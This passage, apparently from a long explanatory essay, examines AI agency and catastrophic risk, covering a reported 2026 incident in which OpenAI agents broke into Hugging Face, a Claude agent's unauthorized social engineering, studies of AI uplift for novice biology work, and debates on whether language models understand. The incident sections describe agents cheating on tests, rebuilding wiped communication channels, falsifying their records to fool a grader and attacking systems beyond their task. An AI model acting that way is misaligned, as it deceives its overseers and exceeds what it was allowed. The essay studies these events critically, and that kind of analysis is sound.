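A chatbot that answers one question and stops scores low on this measure. But AI companies now build systems that browse the web, write code and work toward a goal with little supervision. They train these systems partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts at a task that get a high score. Farrell and colleagues' description of a model that summarizes human writing fits this training less well, because the score depends on whether the task got done, not on whether a person would have written the same thing. Companies build these systems because customers will pay for software that finishes a job, and they would have the same incentive even if everyone called the product a library.

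Some skeptics prefer a stricter definition of agency. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defines it as the ability to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. By this definition, today's AI agents are sophisticated tools, and the people who set their goals are responsible for what the systems do.

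Whether an AI system originates its own goals is a sensible test for assigning blame but a poor measure of danger. In Bostrom's paperclip example, somebody tells the system to make paperclips, and the disaster happens because it doesn't refuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Events in 2026 tested these ideas on real systems. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers share their work, and into some of OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI's agents had been finding ways to communicate and reach the internet since May, according to Social Europe. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which lasted several days, according to enikos.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis.

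Rao describes two rival ways to read the episode, either as the beginning of a machine civilization or as an ordinary security failure with badly contained software. Separating what OpenAI's setup encouraged from what the agents added helps in choosing between them.

The test's setup encouraged much of the agents' behavior. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* notes that the test consisted of 898 hacking exercises, so the agents were supposed to break into computers. Around 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, which encouraged cheating. OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded hacking and coordination in the agents' earlier training. When OpenAI wiped the agents' communication channels between the two phases, the agents built new ones.

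But no human told the agents to attack a real company. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the model knew that it shouldn't attack Hugging Face and that it was breaking the rules. Mitchell objects to words like "knew," but the claim can be put in terms of behavior, since the agents also looked for ways to hide what they had done.

Social Europe reports that the agents did not need the attack to get full marks, because they had already worked out how the test generated its answers. They then acted on the false assumption that a grader would read their reasoning and mark them down for cheating. Much of the attack was an attempt to find out how this imaginary grader worked, and some agents tried to falsify their own records to fool it. Others ended their own runs to produce information that the rest could use.

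A minority of the agents refused to join the attack, calling it unethical and outside the scope of their task. This is awkward for Social Europe's test of agency, which is whether a system refuses on the basis of values. One could reply that these agents were only following their instructions more faithfully than the others. Either way, the setup can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because agents in the same setup behaved differently.

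Social Europe concludes that the incident was "obedience, not rebellion," because the agents broke out to serve an assigned goal. That description seems right, but it isn't reassuring, because Bostrom and Russell have been warning about exactly this kind of AI, one that disregards everything else to serve an assigned goal.

Others objected to the word "rogue" for the better reason that it anthropomorphizes the agents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls this unhelpful and says it hides important issues, and Ahmed (2026), writing in Fortune, worries that such metaphors add to the problem. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, says the agents had no malicious intentions and simply operated within an inadequate system for scoring and detecting what they did. She complains that anthropomorphism shields OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny and even earns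 the company admiration.

She has a point about the scrutiny, since an AI company may well prefer to be known for frighteningly clever software than for leaving holes in its test environment. But *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that people who see only engineering failures, and dismiss other language as "dangerous anthropomorphism," can't usefully describe what is happening. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far that AI is approaching dangerous levels of agency and intelligence.

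These views conflict less than their proponents suggest. The word "tool" is useful for deciding whom to blame, but the functional idea of an agent works better for predicting what happens next. If a zoo leaves a gate open, the zoo is to blame, but people nearby still need to know whether a tortoise or a tiger got out. Someone who knew only that the agents were statistical models of text would have had little reason to expect them to rebuild the channels OpenAI had wiped. The rebuilding would have been less surprising to someone who expected the agents to repeat whatever had raised their scores.

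The incident was far from a takeover. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) uses the phrase "gone rogue" but notes that the agents didn't copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems, so the company could still switch them off. But OpenAI had to notice them first, which took more than two months and happened largely by accident, according to Social Europe.

### Other incidents in 2026

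One weakness of the Hugging Face case is that the agents were taking a hacking test. The Greek summary also describes a case that didn't involve a hacking test. In May, a different group of OpenAI agents got into an abandoned German-language programming wiki. They had been assigned simple data collection, such as looking up demographic or economic figures, but soon began looking for ways to see test questions in advance. The assignments did not encourage this, though the agents again had a test to cheat on.

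The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reported an incident in August, this time with a Claude agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) says the agent engaged in social engineering, or manipulating people to get access to something, during cyber testing. AISI had permitted the testing, but nobody had specifically authorized the social engineering. Manipulating people is a standard part of hacking, so the test probably invited this behavior more than the data-collection tasks invited cheating. It's still a change from 2023, when GPT-4 needed a researcher to suggest going back to the worker.

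In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behavior. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. This standard is functional, since OpenAI could decide that Astra wasn't ready without a view on whether the model had wishes.

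Mitchell does not appear to have commented publicly on the Hugging Face attack as of early October, and Evans's remark in September that AI might be "not just a tool" was not about the attack. The best guide to what Mitchell would say is probably her 2025 column, in which she wrote that AI systems must always remain under human control and supervision. By that standard, OpenAI should never have run a test in which agents could coordinate for weeks without anyone noticing.

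## Whether complex societies would absorb the shock

Anyone using AI to attack humanity, or an AI agent attacking on its own, would still have to overcome police, hospitals, regulators and societies' other defenses. In an interview before the Toronto debate, published by The Hub, Griffiths asked Mitchell whether AI might be the final stress that made an already complex and fragile world collapse. She answered that complex systems are fragile "but they're also resilient," because institutions and technologies form layers that protect us from sudden shocks. She accepted that AI could magnify disinformation and bias and perhaps disrupt economies, but thought none of this would be existential.

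The argument that complex societies would absorb the shock draws more directly on complexity science than the other skeptical arguments do. Mitchell applied it to misuse by a bad actor, the only route to catastrophe she found plausible, and expected society's layers of protection to stop it. Bengio thought that once AIs smarter than people were easy to get, it was "almost certain" that somebody would misuse them. Both could be right, because somebody could try to cause a catastrophe with AI and fail.

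### Five barriers and a common cause

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist who wants to start a pandemic has to get past five barriers. He must learn how to make a suitable virus, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory, avoid the police, and release something that health agencies can't contain. If each barrier independently fails 10% of the time, all five fail once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵).

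The low risk estimate depends heavily on the barriers failing independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If there is also a 1% chance that a common cause defeats all five barriers at once, the total risk rises to about 1%, a thousand times higher. A sixth barrier would cut the original risk to one in a million, but if the common cause defeated it too, the total would still be about 1%.

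A government that makes the weapon itself is one possible common cause, because it has its own laboratories and doesn't need to hide from its own police. A very capable AI might be another, since the same system could explain the biology, help with orders and troubleshoot experiments. Even if it only raised each barrier's failure rate from 10% to 30%, all five would fail about once in 400 attempts.

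So it isn't enough to point out that society has many layers. Mitchell's argument also needs the layers to have different weaknesses.

### Robust yet fragile

Research within complexity science gives reasons for caution about resilience. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle model a forest as a 32-by-32 grid in which each square is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The yield is ρ − ⟨f⟩, where ρ is the share of squares planted and ⟨f⟩ is the average share burned.

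If trees are planted at random, adding more raises the yield only up to a critical density. Beyond it, most trees belong to one huge cluster that a single spark can destroy. A designer who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield. In one version of the model, an algorithm adds trees one at a time wherever they raise the expected yield most, and the yield exceeds 90%. The squares left empty form firebreaks, which are close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare.

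But this forest is vulnerable to two changes that make little difference to a random one. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire spreads through it to the next block. If sparks begin to land evenly across the grid, they often hit the large blocks that the designer hardly protected, and big fires become more common than small ones.

*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) uses the phrase "robust-yet-fragile" for systems that withstand some disturbances but are very sensitive to others. An animal can cope with large changes in its surroundings but die when a microbe damages the regulation that lets it cope. Carlson and Doyle give the example of the internet, which easily survives the loss of a router but is extremely sensitive to bugs in network software.

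Societies put most of their protection in place against threats they expect, so their record against familiar epidemics, crimes and accidents is weaker evidence than it seems about how they would handle a new kind of attack.

The model doesn't prove that society is fragile. Carlson and Doyle warn that it is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system." In their simulated forest, no one cuts new firebreaks after the first fire, whereas people do learn from disasters if enough of them survive the first one.

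A later version of the model supports Mitchell's view. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the forest among many self-interested owners, which is closer to how a society works. With more owners, the forest became more uniform, and its protection depended less on where lightning usually struck. It stayed considerably robust, partly because neighbors ended up cooperating, and it could also become less fragile to changes in the pattern of lightning. So a society without a central planner may cope with surprises better than Carlson and Doyle's forest. But separate ownership helps less if all the owners depend on the same software or supplier.

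### Attackers who search for weak points

Unlike a random shock such as a lightning strike, an attacker searches for a system's weak points. If 999 of 1,000 possible routes into the system are closed, a random shock has a 0.1% chance of hitting the open one, but an attacker who can try them all is certain to find it.

This matters more when each attempt takes an attacker little time and carries little risk. Terrorists who test a biological weapon spend months on it and risk arrest each time. Software can make thousands of attempts in a day, so the comparison with random shocks is especially misleading for attacks on computers.

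Another reply is that some technologies may favor attack so strongly that ordinary layers of defense can't stop it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We have never drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

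Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but somebody would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal. Even if very few people had wanted to destroy a city, those few would have had the means.

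Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom calls the few who would destroy civilization even if it badly hurt them too the "apocalyptic residual."

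That group could be dangerous even if it is small. If ten million people could use some weapon and one in a million of them would, there would be ten attackers. If the barriers stopped each one 90% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. AI could raise this risk by enabling more people to attack, even if nobody's motives changed.

Bostrom also distinguishes how easy an attack is from how much damage it does. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither killed large numbers of people with them, which is some evidence for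 Mitchell's layers, but only when attacks are as difficult as they were for those groups.

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not predict that AI will cause extinction. He sets the threshold for devastation well below that, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He describes a separate version about existential catastrophe. A skeptic can accept that a pandemic might kill a billion people and still doubt that it would kill everyone or prevent the survivors from rebuilding.

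### Defenders and slow laboratories

The skeptics' best answer is that defenders will have AI too, and that an attacker still has to do slow physical work. LeCun told Griffiths that good people are "considerably more numerous and well-funded" than bad actors and so will have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already use AI heavily to take down terrorist propaganda.

Better AI will help defenders most where they can act as quickly as attackers. A company can use AI to find a flaw in its software and send the repair to millions of customers within hours. AI might also help to design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of others, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. Defenders can prepare, for example by monitoring for new diseases and stockpiling protective equipment, but they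 have to pay for this before they know whether an attack will come.

The slowness of physical work is a strong objection to one of Tegmark's claims. He told Griffiths that an AI could do a year's worth of research in nine hours, and could therefore work out far faster than people how to make a weapon that kills everyone. That might be true of reading and calculation, but better advice doesn't make cells grow faster. An experimenter also has to learn by practice what healthy cells look like and how to avoid contaminating them.

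Laws are also layers. Mitchell expected governments to regulate AI, as she agreed they had regulated the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Tegmark credited biologists with the 1970s ban on biological weapons. But both examples required people who took the danger seriously, and a society that relies on its resilience may be slower to build the layers it needs.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI weakens these barriers comes from biology, because researchers have tested people with and without it. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus used to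 deliver genes, not a dangerous pathogen.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 people to use the internet alone. They had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so refusals by those filters don't explain the results. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

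Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants found the models helpful for step-by-step instructions, but the models often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

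This result supports the skeptics, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with no benefit or a substantial one, but probably not with a tenfold increase.

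The trial also left out some barriers, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials secretly. But they worked alone for half days, and a determined group might have more time and skill.

The result was very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models were also from mid-2025. Novices with AI outscored experts working without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

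Together, the two studies support part of Mitchell's argument. AI greatly weakened the knowledge barrier, while the laboratory skill barrier mostly held, so the two didn't fail together. But protection now depends more on the second barrier, and both studies used models that were about a year old by the summer of 2026.

### Stronger models and missing trials

No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models was known by October 2026, but Anthropic gave its own judgment in the June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5. It treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judges that it falls short of the company's threshold for novel ones. Anthropic says this judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news summary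 of the release, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons.

These judgments are consistent with the trial, which tested novices. A well-resourced group may already have trained staff and a laboratory, so the barrier that stopped most of the novices would matter less. There are far fewer such groups, and many would have reason to fear a disease that could spread to their own people.

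Mitchell would probably want better evidence than a company's opinion of its own product. She told Griffiths that it is "great marketing" to say that your AI could destroy humanity. That incentive is a reason to want independent trials, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's judgment is wrong.

Anthropic has added its own barrier. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published in September, describes two forms of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

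This barrier is weaker in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares its Beam model with 12 other open models. On questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 scored between 48% and 61%, above a reference score of 31% for human experts. In a separate test of high-risk biological requests, Beam refused about 65%, but ten of the 13 models refused 36% or fewer. Hong and colleagues found that answering questions isn't the same as succeeding in a laboratory, but terrorists can use open models without permission from a company such as Anthropic.

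Reflection AI also ran a small trial, the only later one with human participants that a search for this topic found. Twenty people tried to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, and the company found no statistically significant difference between the help they got from Beam and the help they got from Kimi K3, another open model. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the trial can't update Hong and colleagues' result.

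The company used the trial to help judge Beam's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what comparable open models already pose. It is sensible for one company to assess this before a release, but the assessment can miss a gradual change. If each new model made an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the chance of success would double after about 15 releases.

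## What it would mean for a language model to understand

The models in the laboratory trial with novices were helpful in some ways and unreliable in others. Mitchell takes this kind of unevenness as a sign that language models don't understand the world as people do. But researchers disagree about what counts as understanding, and some think the models already have it.

### Two camps and a survey

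In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2023, Mitchell and Krakauer described the dispute as it was intensifying. They write that until a few years earlier, AI researchers mostly agreed that their systems understood nothing. Face-recognition software, for example, doesn't understand that faces are parts of bodies. Then language models began to write so well that some researchers changed their minds.

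The institute has people on both sides of this debate. One camp holds that language models truly understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. It includes Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president and SFI External Professor, who wrote in 2021 that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts."

The other camp holds that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. People know what a tickle is because they have felt one, whereas a model can connect the word "tickle" only to other words. On this view, anyone who sees understanding in a chatbot has fallen for the Eliza effect, named after a very simple 1960s chatbot that fooled people into believing it understood them.

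A 2022 survey asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense." Of the 480 who answered, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

The survey is good evidence that the field was divided, but a poor guide to what either half believed about any actual system. Someone could agree with the survey's statement and still think that every model of 2022 understood nothing. Anyone who disagreed was ruling out understanding in all text-only models, however large, but not in models that also learn from images, as today's leading ones do.

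### Concepts and shortcuts

Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding depends on concepts, meaning internal models of things, situations and events, including what causes what. If you have a concept of a bridge, you can predict what will happen when someone removes the pillars, even if you have never seen anyone do it. You can also explain your prediction, or work out what would have happened if the pillars had stayed.

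Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer contrast concepts with shortcuts, which are patterns in test items that let a model answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Their example is BERT, an early language model that scored nearly as well as people on a test of arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose whether "grand theft auto is a felony" or "grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted the argument.

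Other researchers found that certain words in the statements, such as "not," helped predict the right answer. When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

This is convincing for BERT. Mitchell and Krakauer also conclude more broadly that larger models can exploit patterns too subtle for anyone to notice, so perhaps every test contains shortcuts that allow a near-perfect score. The warning is sensible, but if we accept it without limit, no test score could count as evidence that a model understands.

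They seem aware of the problem, since they ask whether it would still make sense to call such patterns "spurious" if the patterns gave a machine all the abilities that understanding gives people. They suggest there may be several kinds of understanding, suited to different problems as species are to different environments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, might have a kind that no human shares. They expect statistical models to do best where people have recorded an enormous amount of knowledge, and human understanding where knowledge is scarce but the causes are clear. To tell the kinds apart, they say, researchers need methods that reveal the mechanisms inside a system.

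### Doing more with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets a stricter standard for intelligence. (The second Krakauer is John, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins.) It reserves the term for solving problems quickly and efficiently, using ideas that adapt easily to new uses. The paper calls this doing "more with less" and distinguishes it from mere capability, which does "more with more" by adding data and parameters.

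Addition shows the difference. A table of every sum of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and a table for numbers below a million has a trillion. A child instead learns the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, which together work for numbers of any length. The child and the smaller table would get the same score on a test of adding three-digit numbers, but the table would have no entries for four-digit numbers.

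Krakauer and colleagues don't call a calculator intelligent, even though it uses compact rules, because it can't adapt those rules to a new purpose. They contrast this with the inverse square law, by which gravity is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. Physicists found the same pattern in electric forces and in sound, and someone who understands it in one case can recognize it in another. By their standard, an intelligent system needs compact ideas and the ability to reuse them by analogy.

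They use this standard to criticize how AI researchers talk about "emergence." Researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models grow. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. This jump doesn't show whether the largest model found the rule for carrying or just memorized more of the table, since a network that size has plenty of room for a million sums.

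Krakauer and colleagues say that in complexity science, a property is emergent only if it allows a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. An engineer can use pressure and other bulk properties to predict how water flows, without tracking any molecules. To establish emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find something equally compact inside the network. In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues described the evidence for this as provocative but incomplete.

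No language model can be a lookup table for language as a whole. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, while a model has perhaps 10¹¹ or 10¹² parameters. Nearly all those sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the parameters. A model that handles new sentences must therefore generalize, and the dispute is over whether it does so with a few broad rules or very many narrow ones.

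The standard describes well what people admire in science. It also makes efficiency part of the meaning of "intelligence," so a machine that solved every problem we can, but used a thousand times the energy and memory, might not qualify. Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models are likely to exceed people at many tasks, as calculators already do at arithmetic.

### Bodies and experiments

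In her 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell argues that training on language alone won't give models humanlike understanding, because they lack the bodies, curiosity and concern for consequences that people have. Unlike people, models also don't constantly intervene in the world to see what happens.

Intervening matters because it separates causes from coincidences. A toddler who keeps pushing cups off a table learns far more reliably what makes them fall than one who only watches. Caring may matter too, since someone who will suffer from a mistake has a reason to check their beliefs.

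But text records many of other people's experiments, so a reader can learn about causes secondhand. People can understand black holes, for example, without having been near one. Mitchell grants that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. Her argument is much stronger for bodily sensations such as tickles than for abstract subjects such as tax law.

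It also fits current models less well than those of 2022. During reinforcement learning, a model may run a program, get an error message and try something else. That is a form of intervention, although the environment is narrow and the developers choose the goal.

Mitchell's main evidence is the systems' errors, which she finds too bizarre and unpredictable to come from a mind like ours. She concludes that whatever models of the world these systems may have, they "are not like ours." This is a careful claim, and weaker than saying that they have none. A model unlike ours can still be useful, as a bat's model of a cave is for navigation.

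### Prediction and a board game

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding the world. In a 2023 interview that Mitchell quotes, he said a network trained this way is learning "a world model," which includes people's hopes and motivations. Hinton has gone further, saying that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge.

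Suppose a model is given "She dropped an ice cube into the hot tea, and soon it had" and has to predict the next word. It could choose "melted" because that word often follows "ice." But if it also has to make good predictions about butter in a pan, snow on a car and a candle in the sun, learning something about heat would take less capacity than storing every case separately. Training a model to predict text well therefore favors learning how the world works.

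Rewarding a model for right answers doesn't guarantee that it will learn to understand language, because BERT was also trained that way and learned to use the word "not" as a cue. Sutskever said in late 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people," so even he doesn't think that what they have learned matches human understanding.

Researchers first tried to settle the question by examining Othello-GPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as a possible case of real emergence, but they note that a later study claimed the representation was really a large "bag of heuristics," or rules of thumb. They add that there was only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict legal moves.

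A rule of thumb might be that if a player has just moved to one square, the piece on a neighboring square has probably changed color. With enough rules like this, the network could keep track of the whole board. It would then have a model of its small world, but not the compact one that Krakauer and colleagues are looking for.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a large commercial model. It looked for concepts inside Anthropic's Claude models. A neural network processes text in stages called layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated J, the average of ∂h_final/∂h_layer over a thousand samples of text. J measures how a small change at that layer typically affects the final layer,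 and hence what the model says then or later. They used J to find, for each word in the vocabulary, the pattern in h that makes the model more likely to say it.

Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is." The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but its pattern became active in the middle layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant," the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 prompts worked in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

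The swap matters because it tested whether the "spider" pattern affected the model's answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the alternative to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the "spider" pattern already contained a bit of "8." Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the number did, so the model apparently used the animal before it had worked out the answer.

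In another experiment, they replaced "France" with "China" while the model was answering questions about France. It gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 192 similar trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps worked, and 101 worked when they doubled the strength of the change. Country swaps worked best and number swaps worked poorly.

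Looking up a fact in two steps is a modest case of doing more with less. Suppose a model stores 50 countries, with 20 clues that point to each and 10 facts about each. If it linked every clue directly to every fact about its country, it would need 10,000 links (50 × 20 × 10). If it first identified the country and then looked up the fact, it would need only 1,500 (50 × 20 + 50 × 10).

Some of the results support both camps. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, replacing its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the strongest of these patterns throughout the middle layers. The model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with several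 steps fell to near zero. The skeptics are right, then, that fluent writing needs little of what we'd call reasoning, but Claude needed something beyond fluency to answer harder questions.

Krakauer and colleagues describe people and monkeys who learned to associate symbols by trial and error and developed similar patterns of brain activity. A person who hears the rule can develop the pattern in minutes, and they say nobody has demonstrated anything like this in a language model. One relevant result comes from Claude, which keeps track of line length when it writes text with regular line breaks. Numbers appeared among its active patterns only when a question required the length, so a sentence of instruction had changed what was active inside the model. This falls short of the human case, because Claude had already learned to count characters during training.

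### Why it might still be rules of thumb

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues were mostly impressed. Dehaene and Naccache think that such methods can settle whether language models are mere "parrots." They mention another model, trained only on written chess moves, that contained a detailed map of the board and an estimate of the opponent's strength. Their enthusiasm should carry slightly less weight because they helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the Claude study. They also stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events.

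A skeptic can accept all the experiments on Claude and still doubt that it has compact rules. Neel Nanda, who leads research on how language models work internally at Google DeepMind, points out in his commentary that the method finds the variables in a computation, not the procedure that connects them. It can show that the model went from "ant" to 6, but that step could be a lookup in a table. People may also have only a table for facts like this, since no rule leads from China to Beijing.

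Arithmetic would be a better test, because there is a rule to find. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order, the same order in which a person would work them out. This doesn't show how it got from 4 and 17 to 21. Krakauer and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic study's conclusion that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe a model's mechanisms, even in fairly simple cases. Such a graph is close to the opposite of a compact description.

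Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which lists active concepts but doesn't show how they fit together. You can't tell from a list containing "dog," "man" and "bite" who bit whom. The patterns also account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

Nanda and two junior researchers tried to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Several worked, at least weakly, but those on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden step. That makes the result hard to interpret, because the patterns for "France" and "Paris" may be similar. Nanda suspects that his team's mistakes or the weaker model explain the failures, and he still finds the main claim persuasive. But Anthropic was studying its own models, so more replications by outsiders would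 be useful.

### Questions for experiments and questions about words

Mitchell and Krakauer asked in 2022 whether language models build anything like human concepts without physical experience. Experimenters can test this by changing a representation in a model and seeing which answers change. The results so far suggest that some models use the same representations of some things, such as countries and animals, for several purposes.

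Researchers can also test whether an ability comes from one rule or thousands, though this is harder. Anyone who thinks a model adds by a compact rule should be able to write the rule down, use it to predict which sums the model will get wrong, and check the prediction on longer numbers. To test the argument about bodies, researchers could train two similar models, one on text alone and one that also controls a robot. If Mitchell is right, the second should make fewer bizarre mistakes in general, not just about cups and other objects the robot handles.

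No experiment can decide whether a system without sensations "really" understands the word "tickle," because two people could agree on everything the system can do and everything inside it, and still disagree about whether it understands. Nor can an experiment decide whether a model that solves hard problems with a million narrow rules is intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues would call it capable and other people would call it intelligent, but both groups would make the same predictions about its behavior.

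*Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer never define understanding, and proposes a framework for specifying which questions a system must answer, which answers are acceptable, and which explanations it must give. Behavioral tests can measure whether a model can answer a particular set of questions about contracts and justify its answers, so one could ask that instead of whether it understands law.

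But a good explanation need not describe how the system reached its answer. Dehaene and Naccache note that when a language model explains how it added two numbers, its account has little to do with what happened inside it. They add that people, too, often give fictitious accounts of their own thinking.

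## How claims about language model limits fared against reasoning models

Experiments can show whether a model solves a given kind of problem, though they can't settle what the word "understanding" means. Mitchell and her colleagues have published many such tests. The early ones used models that predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps. Some of the weaknesses they found may therefore have been specific to those earlier models rather than common to all language models.

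### Colored grids in 2023

Several of the tests use puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small colored grids, one from before a change and one from after. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge that people are born with or learn very early, such as what an object is or how to count a few things.

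A solver that gets one counting puzzle right may have found a trick that works only on that puzzle. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore has ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different." Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. In one puzzle, every "before" grid contains several objects, and the "after" grid is missing the highest and the lowest.

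They gave the test to 415 people, to GPT-4 and to the two best programs from a 2020 ARC competition, and allowed three guesses per grid. People averaged 91% across the concepts and scored at least 83% on every one. GPT-4 averaged 19%, while the competition's winner averaged 51% by searching through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations.

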